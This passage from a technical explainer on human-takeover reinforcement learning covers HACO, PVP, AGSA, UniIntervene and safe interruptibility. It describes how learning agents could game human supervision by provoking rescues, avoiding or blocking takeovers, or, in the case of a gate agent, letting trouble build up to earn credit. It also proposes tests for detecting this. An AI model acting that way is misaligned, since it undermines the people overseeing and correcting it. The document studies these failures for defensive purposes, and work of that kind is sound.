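Li and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's failure to the small number of important corrections, which it doesn't weight more heavily than the rest. IWR gives them more weight, and it learned some of the actions needed to escape danger. Neither method accounts for an action's later effects. HACO can favor an action because of what happens several steps later, which they give as a reason for its advantage over imitation.

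Imitation methods sometimes did better than HACO. When Peng and colleagues tested them in CARLA, HG-DAgger succeeded in 47 per cent of tests and IWR in 60 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for HACO. PVP did best, at 73 per cent. So the ranking depends on the simulator, the settings and the people involved, as well as on the learning rule.

The CARLA results also offer a rough check on whether PVP agents provoke takeovers. The human drove about 28 per cent of the training steps with HG-DAgger, 24 per cent with IWR and 28 per cent with PVP. HG-DAgger and IWR are imitation methods that give the agent no incentive to provoke takeovers, so PVP's similar share is evidence against many provoked takeovers. The evidence is weak, because a PVP agent drives better and so should have needed fewer rescues.

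### When does a learner ignore takeovers?

Ideally, an agent would have no incentive either to provoke takeovers or to avoid them. Penalizing takeovers gives it a reason to avoid them. That is harmless if the agent can avoid takeovers only by driving well, but less so if it could also block the human's controls. Researchers have therefore looked for learning agents whose choices don't depend on takeovers.

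Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) formally defined this idea in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In their model, an outside supervisor sometimes replaces the agent's policy with another. The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best with no further interruptions. Such an agent would treat the road edge as dangerous even if a person had rescued it there many times, because it would judge the edge by what happens without a rescue.

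Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Its bootstrapping target uses the highest-valued next action, as PVP's does. Ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible, because it uses what Langlois and Everitt later called the empirical target, which is based on the action executed. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the virtual target, which is based on the agent's own choice.

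Langlois and Everitt, who reached a similar division five years later, also considered methods that have no step-by-step values, such as evolution strategies. These try many small variations of a policy and move toward those that earn the most total reward. If a supervisor is present during the trials, the total includes whatever the supervisor contributed. Applied to a human who rescues the car and so raises its reward, the results of both papers imply the following:

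| Learning method | What it uses to judge an action | Effect of helpful takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest-valued next action | Ignores them in the long run |
| Sarsa with the virtual target | The agent's own next action | Ignores them in the long run |
| Sarsa with the empirical target | The next action that was executed | Favours states where a takeover follows |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward under supervision | Favours any behaviour that brings a takeover |

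The methods in the last two rows assign credit differently at the road edge. Sarsa with the empirical target gives a high value to reaching the edge, because the human's steering comes next. But it credits the outcome of that steering to the human's action, not to the agent's proposal to keep going right. An evolution strategy doesn't separate the two, so if proposing to steer off the road makes the human take over and finish the trip, the policy that made the proposal gets all the reward.

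The guarantees for the first two rows depend on strong assumptions. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the agent must be able to reach every state from every other. The agent's learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and the supervisor must sometimes let those actions happen. In Orseau and Armstrong's analysis, the probability of interruption can approach 1 over time, but only slowly enough for the agent to keep gathering this experience.

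That condition doesn't hold if a human always stops the car at the road edge. A simulator could restore it by occasionally letting the car go over the edge, but this would cause more crashes.

The guarantee also requires a reward that doesn't depend on takeovers. PVP uses the same kind of target as Q-learning, but its +1 labels exist only because a human took over, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. *Q-OIL*'s task critic comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Its reward depends only on the task, its target uses the robot's own next action, and the critic excludes the bonus. The guarantee still doesn't strictly apply because *Q-OIL* uses neural networks and continuous movements, but the method does separate takeovers from the task as the theory requires.

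### Letting a learned module decide

Some methods replace the watching human with a learned module that decides when the agent needs help. This doesn't remove the incentive by itself, because the incentive depends on how the agent learns from the module's decisions. In EGPO, the supervisor was a program, and agents trained without a limit on takeovers still drove straight at the road boundary.

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan describe a method called AGSA. A second agent, the gate, monitors the learner and requests a human takeover when it predicts trouble, so the person doesn't have to watch the car all the time. The person drives for a fixed number of steps, then says whether the request was justified and whether this stretch of driving was better than the previous one. The gate learns from both answers.

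The learner receives −1 for its last action before a takeover and 0 for every other action. It doesn't train on the human-driven steps and treats the takeover as the end of the episode, so a successful rescue can't raise the value of driving toward the boundary. At γ = 0.99, the action just before the penalized one has a value of −0.99. The best total the learner can get is 0, by never triggering a takeover.

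AGSA thus removes the benefit of a takeover, but it also penalizes it with a flat penalty, like the one that left HACO's car standing at its starting point. The gate is supposed to request help when the learner is stuck as well as when it is in danger, which would penalize standing still. If the gate misses some kinds of bad driving, however, the learner can get a perfect score of 0 by driving badly in those ways, so it has an incentive to find them rather than to trigger the gate.

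In an experiment with a simulated two-legged walker, the learner's score depended heavily on the gate. The learner averaged 117.6 with AGSA's own gate. When Xue and colleagues replaced that gate with a module that imitated earlier takeover decisions, but trained the learner in the same way, the score fell to 6.2. With a gate that triggered a request for help whenever the learner was uncertain, the score was 17.8. Trained programs stood in for the human in all these runs.

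They also tested AGSA in MetaDrive with students who had little or no experience with the simulator. To imitate remote driving, they added random delays to the controls. After 20,000 steps, AGSA agents succeeded in 40 per cent of tests, compared with 17 per cent for PVP and 19 per cent for RLIF, a method that gives the same −1 penalty but lets the human decide when to take over. These conditions were much harder than those in PVP's own experiments, where agents trained for twice as long and usually succeeded.

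AGSA required human involvement in 39.5 per cent of steps, compared with 100 per cent for PVP and RLIF. Involvement includes watching as well as driving, so the difference shows that people had more time to rest with AGSA, but not that its learner needed fewer takeovers.

The gate could also have an incentive of its own. It earns credit when a person judges its request for help justified, and it maximises its total credit over time, so it might gain from repeatedly letting the learner get into trouble and then requesting help. Xue and colleagues don't report this behaviour, but their proof of a minimum level of performance doesn't rule it out, because the proof assumes a gate trained only on comparisons between stretches of human driving.

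UniIntervene, a robot-arm system from Deng, Gao and colleagues, also automates the rescue. One part of the module estimates how close the robot is to finishing, as a value V that rises with progress. Another looks for a lack of progress over the last K steps by calculating

(1 − V) · Σ γᵣⁱ · [ε − ΔV]

ΔV is the change in value at each of those steps, ε is the progress expected per step, and γᵣⁱ gives less weight to older steps. Suppose V has been stuck at 0.4 for five steps and the expected progress is 0.02 per step. Ignoring the weights, the result is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The same delay at V = 0.9 gives 0.01, so the module allows longer delays when the task is nearly finished.

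When this signal is high enough, the module searches its record of past rescues for a similar situation and the better state that followed. A separate recovery policy then moves the arm toward a state like that one. The human takes over only if this fails.

The learning policy can trigger the module's automatic recovery as well as human takeovers. The stated training goal subtracts a penalty when a human intervenes but not when the module does, so a policy that stalls can reach a more promising state without a penalty. The recovery also goes into the replay buffer, so the value function could credit the stall with the progress that followed, as it might with a human rescue. Whether this happens depends on the same details as before, such as whose next action the target uses and how well the network estimates what would have happened without help.

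Across five real tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL raised the average success rate from 81 to 88 per cent and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. The policy clearly didn't become so dependent on rescue that it failed. But the lower human share doesn't necessarily mean the policy needed less help, because the recovery policy had taken over some of the human's work. To find out, a researcher would have to count the steps driven by either the human or the recovery policy and check whether the total falls as training continues.

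## How can a trainer notice that takeovers are being provoked?

A takeover method may not remove the incentive to provoke takeovers, so it makes sense to check for provoked takeovers during training. A trainer can learn very little about a supervised agent from a low accident count, although accidents are the easiest thing to count.

### Why few accidents in training prove little

The proof of HACO's limit on training failures shows why. Li and colleagues apply the limit to V, the expected number of unsafe steps during training, with later steps discounted:

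V ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · [ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ)]

Three of the terms describe the human:

- ε is the highest chance, in any state, that the human's own action is unsafe.
- κ limits the range of unsafe actions that the human would fail to override.
- K′ is the size of the range of actions the human tolerates, in the state where they tolerate the most.

V describes the mixed policy. The proof starts with the risk of the human driving alone and adds the extra risk from the agent. The agent adds no risk when the human overrides it, because the human is then driving. The calculation therefore leaves out overridden proposals, which a trainer would need to see to detect provoked takeovers.

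If the human never makes an unsafe move and always stops the agent's unsafe moves, ε and κ are both 0. The limit on V is then also 0, so training has no failures, whether the agent is perfect or proposes steering off the road at every step. In an unsupervised test, the second agent would leave the road within seconds.

The theorem also gives a weaker guarantee than its published form suggests. The last line of the proof contains ε², but the line above it gives only ε. The earlier version of the theorem in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* has a single ε in the matching term, so the square is probably a mistake, and Huang and colleagues repeat it. With γ = 0.99, ε = κ = 0.001 and K′ = 1, correcting it raises the limit from about 0.2 unsafe steps to about 10.

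Another step of the proof replaces the agent's probability of choosing each tolerated action with 1. This is valid for a finite list of actions, but steering is continuous, and a probability density can be higher than 1. An agent that concentrates its actions on the few unsafe ones the human tends to miss could therefore exceed the limit, so the theorem needs an extra condition there on how concentrated the agent's policy can be.

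### Testing the agent alone

Trainers can remove the human's contribution by testing the agent without supervision, and they can repeat the test throughout training. Li and colleagues tested their agent after every training iteration, with 100 steps per iteration according to their settings. In the simulator experiments with PVP4Real, Peng and colleagues ran 100 test drives after every 200 training steps, or 20,000 test drives for each agent over 40,000 steps.

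The success rate over 100 test drives shows whether the agent is learning to drive, but small changes in it mean little. If the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent, the measured rate typically varies by about 4 percentage points by chance alone.

Trainers should also record how each drive fails. Peng and colleagues count collisions and road departures separately, which makes it easy to distinguish an agent that heads for the edge from one that hits traffic cones. A combined count can be confusing. For example, when EGPO had no limit on takeovers, its agents had a test cost of 1.00 per drive in all five runs. The paper attributes this to leaving the road, but its definition of the cost mentions only collisions.

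On a real road, a safety driver has to stay in the car, but they can end the test and record a failure when the car gets too close to the edge. The trainer should keep these drives out of the replay buffer so that the agent can't learn from the rescue.

An agent that does poorly in tests may be provoking takeovers, or it may not be able to drive yet. A trainer has more reason to suspect provocation if the human drives a growing share of the training steps while the agent's own success rate stays flat or falls.

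### Reading the takeover rate

Published takeover rates give trainers a rough idea of what to expect. The Huang and colleagues paper reports results for HAIM-DRL and for its own runs of HACO:

| Measurement | HACO, original runs | HACO, run again for comparison | HAIM-DRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven steps out of 30,000 | 8,316 (27.7%) | 8,369 (27.9%) | 7,759 (25.9%) |
| Takeover rate at 20,000 steps | shown only as a curve | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |
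| Takeover cost per trip at 20,000 steps | shown only as a curve | about 20 | about 10 |

All of these agents were penalized for takeovers, and their takeover rates fell during training. No comparable takeover-rate curve exists for an agent known to provoke takeovers. The papers' other results are also suspiciously similar, so their agreement on falling takeover rates adds little confidence.

The rate and the total share of human driving can differ because Li and colleagues calculate the rate separately for each trip. If the human drives 100 steps of a 1,000-step trip and 40 steps of a 50-step trip, the average rate per trip is 45 per cent, but the human drove only 13 per cent of all steps. Many trips may be short early in training, so recording both figures is useful.

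Recording the number of takeovers also helps, because the rate doesn't distinguish many short takeovers from a few long ones. HACO's cost is at most 2 per takeover, so a cost of 20 implies at least ten takeovers per trip. Trips last at most 1,000 steps, so at a rate of 0.3 the human drove no more than about 300 steps per trip. On average, each takeover therefore lasted at most about 30 steps, or three seconds. This estimate assumes that the plotted cost follows the published formula.

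A falling takeover rate is reassuring because an agent that increasingly relied on rescue would normally push it up. But it doesn't prove that the agent has stopped provoking takeovers, or that it never started. Early in training, the human might drive 40 per cent of the steps because the agent makes many mistakes. If the rate later falls to 20 per cent, provoked takeovers could account for most of that 20 per cent.

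Even a very low takeover rate can hide the problem. If an agent drives well for 100 steps, then heads for the edge and needs a five-step rescue, the human drives only about 5 per cent of the time, far less than in the HACO experiments. But without the human, the car would leave the road after about ten seconds.

A tired or more trusting supervisor may also wait longer before taking over, which lowers the takeover rate even if the agent's driving stays the same. Harder traffic can raise the rate without any provoked takeovers, as it did during the campus drives in Tianjin. Trainers can check for both effects by periodically testing the agent in the same scenes with a programmed supervisor that follows fixed rules.

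### The seconds before a takeover

The steps before each takeover are more informative than the takeover rate. The algorithm already stores the car's state at every step, so a trainer can reconstruct how the car reached the edge of the road.

Where takeovers happen is a useful clue. A poor driver should have most trouble on bends, at junctions and near obstacles, while an agent that provokes takeovers has a reason to approach the road edge even on a clear, straight road. If such approaches become more frequent or more direct as training continues, inexperience is a less convincing explanation.

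The trainer can also measure how soon the car heads for the edge again after the human hands back control. In the repeated-drift example, the agent gains by starting the next drift immediately. A poor driver may also drift again quickly, but the delay should normally grow as it learns.

HACO keeps recording the agent's proposed actions while the human drives, so a trainer can compare them with the human's. With an exact table of values, approaching the edge becomes attractive once the agent has learned to steer back from it. Such an agent would agree with the human's correction during the takeover, then head for the edge again after regaining control. An agent that can't steer would be more likely to disagree with the human both during and after the takeover.

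If an agent agrees with the human's correction and then approaches the boundary again, that would therefore be fairly strong evidence that it is provoking takeovers. The absence of this pattern would prove little, because errors in a neural network can make the approach attractive before the agent has learned to recover. A falling takeover cost isn't always a good sign either, since an agent could agree with every correction and still cause the takeovers. Li and colleagues interpret the fall in HACO's cost as a sign of both fewer takeovers and closer agreement with the human.

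### A test that separates provocation from poor driving

A trainer can't tell provocation from poor driving by comparing HACO agents trained with and without the takeover cost, because removing the cost also removes information about the agent's mistakes. Switching off the supervisor after training doesn't help either, because the state Li and colleagues describe doesn't include whether a supervisor is present.

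A simulator experiment could separate the two explanations by telling the agent whether a takeover is possible:

1. Add a number to the state that is 1 when a supervisor can take over on this trip and 0 when nobody can.
2. Train two matched groups of agents, one with a takeover cost and one without. Give both the same task reward, scenes and programmed supervisor.
3. Make the supervisor available on a random half of the training trips. On the other half, let the car leave the road if the agent steers off it.
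4. After training, place every agent in the same positions in the middle of a clear, straight lane. Set the number to 1 and then to 0, and count how often the agent heads for the edge.

Each trial in the last step should end before a takeover would begin. Otherwise, a rescued car could approach the edge many times in one trial, while an unrescued car could leave the road only once.

The two explanations predict different results:

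| Agent | Takeovers available? | Approaches if the agent provokes takeovers | Approaches if it drives poorly without the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover cost | Yes | Many | Many |
| No takeover cost | No | Few | Many |
| Takeover cost | Yes | Few | Few |
| Takeover cost | No | Few | Few |

The second row matters most. An agent that drives toward the edge of the road mainly when a human can take over has learned to respond to that possibility. If it does so equally often when nobody can take over, it probably hasn't learned to drive properly.

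Both explanations could be partly right. Suppose that, in 1,000 trials, agents without the cost approach the edge 300 times when takeovers are available and 100 times when they aren't, while agents with the cost do so 50 times in either case. The drop from 300 to 100 when takeovers are unavailable would suggest provocation, and the drop from 100 to 50 with the cost would suggest that the cost also teaches the agent to drive.

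The task reward is necessary because HACO would have no takeovers, and so no new labels, on the unsupervised trips. Those trips also let the agent learn from leaving the road, which it rarely can when a person is always watching. This could make provocation less likely than in ordinary takeover training, so a positive result would be stronger evidence than a negative one.

This experiment is a proposal. The closest published case is in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, which compares agents trained with and without a limit on takeovers. Agents without the limit did much worse than ordinary SAC agents, which correspond to EGPO with an expert that never intervenes. The SAC agents had no takeover penalty either, so the unpenalized takeovers probably did some harm. But the SAC agents could also learn from crashing, which the expert prevented in the other runs. The paper doesn't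 count approaches to the road edge or train one agent under both conditions, so it can't show how much of the harm came from provocation.

### How realistic is a simulated supervisor?

A person would need more than eight hours to supervise ten training runs as long as HACO's, and their reactions could change during that time. A programmed supervisor avoids these problems, but the result then depends on when it takes over and how well it drives.

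The expert in the PVP4Real experiments considers one action in one state and intervenes before the car moves. People in *Q-OIL*, by contrast, tended to take over when progress stalled. Its eight participants supervised simulated robot arms on three tasks while the robots were learning, which produced 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps.

The researchers used a trained reference policy as a standard of good performance for judging the participants' corrections. They estimated how many steps each action would leave before the task was complete. On average, this number was 3.16 times as high after a human correction as after the reference policy's action. It was 1.91 times as high for demonstrations in which a person performed the task.

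Many corrections were far from ideal. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from completing the task than when the person took control. The human's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant.

The researchers used these results to build a simulated supervisor. It compares the estimated value of the current state with the value k steps earlier:

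progress = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ)

If progress is below a set threshold, the supervisor takes over with one probability, and otherwise with another. The researchers chose k and the threshold by comparing the model's predictions with when people took over. They then tested three models on human data that they had kept separate:

| Model | Predicted takeovers that were correct | Human takeovers it predicted |
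|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human takeover rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Recent progress was the best predictor, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted were wrong. The model was better at comparing training methods. It ranked six of them in the same order as experiments with four people did, although a match in such a small comparison could be due to chance.

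These results may not apply fully to driving. The paper reports that participants took over when they thought the robot was failing or not making enough progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the instruction could partly explain the finding. A stalled robot arm can often wait for help, but a car may be making good progress just before it goes off the road. Drivers are also likely to respond to immediate danger.

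The choice of supervisor affects what the separating test can detect. A supervisor like PVP4Real's may stop the first turn toward the boundary, so the car never gets near the edge, even if the agent keeps proposing to go there. Researchers should therefore count the agent's proposals as well as the car's movements. A slower supervisor allows several approach actions before each takeover, so bootstrapping can pass credit back to them.

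An agent's incentive to provoke takeovers also depends on how much better the supervisor drives. If the agent can finish half of its trips alone, a supervisor who finishes 95 per cent can raise its success rate by 45 percentage points, while one who finishes 60 per cent can raise it by only 10. Testing with an unusually capable expert could therefore exaggerate the incentive that real supervisors create.

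In the EGPO experiments, the success rate fell from 85 to 57 per cent when the researchers replaced the probability threshold with a rule that triggered a takeover whenever the car got too close to another vehicle or the road boundary. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of writing rules for every dangerous situation.

It therefore makes sense to run the separating test with at least two programmed supervisors. One could judge each action immediately, and the other could respond to danger or stalled progress after a delay and sometimes make poor corrections. If the agent provokes takeovers from only one of them, a few runs with human drivers could show which supervisor is closer to real training.
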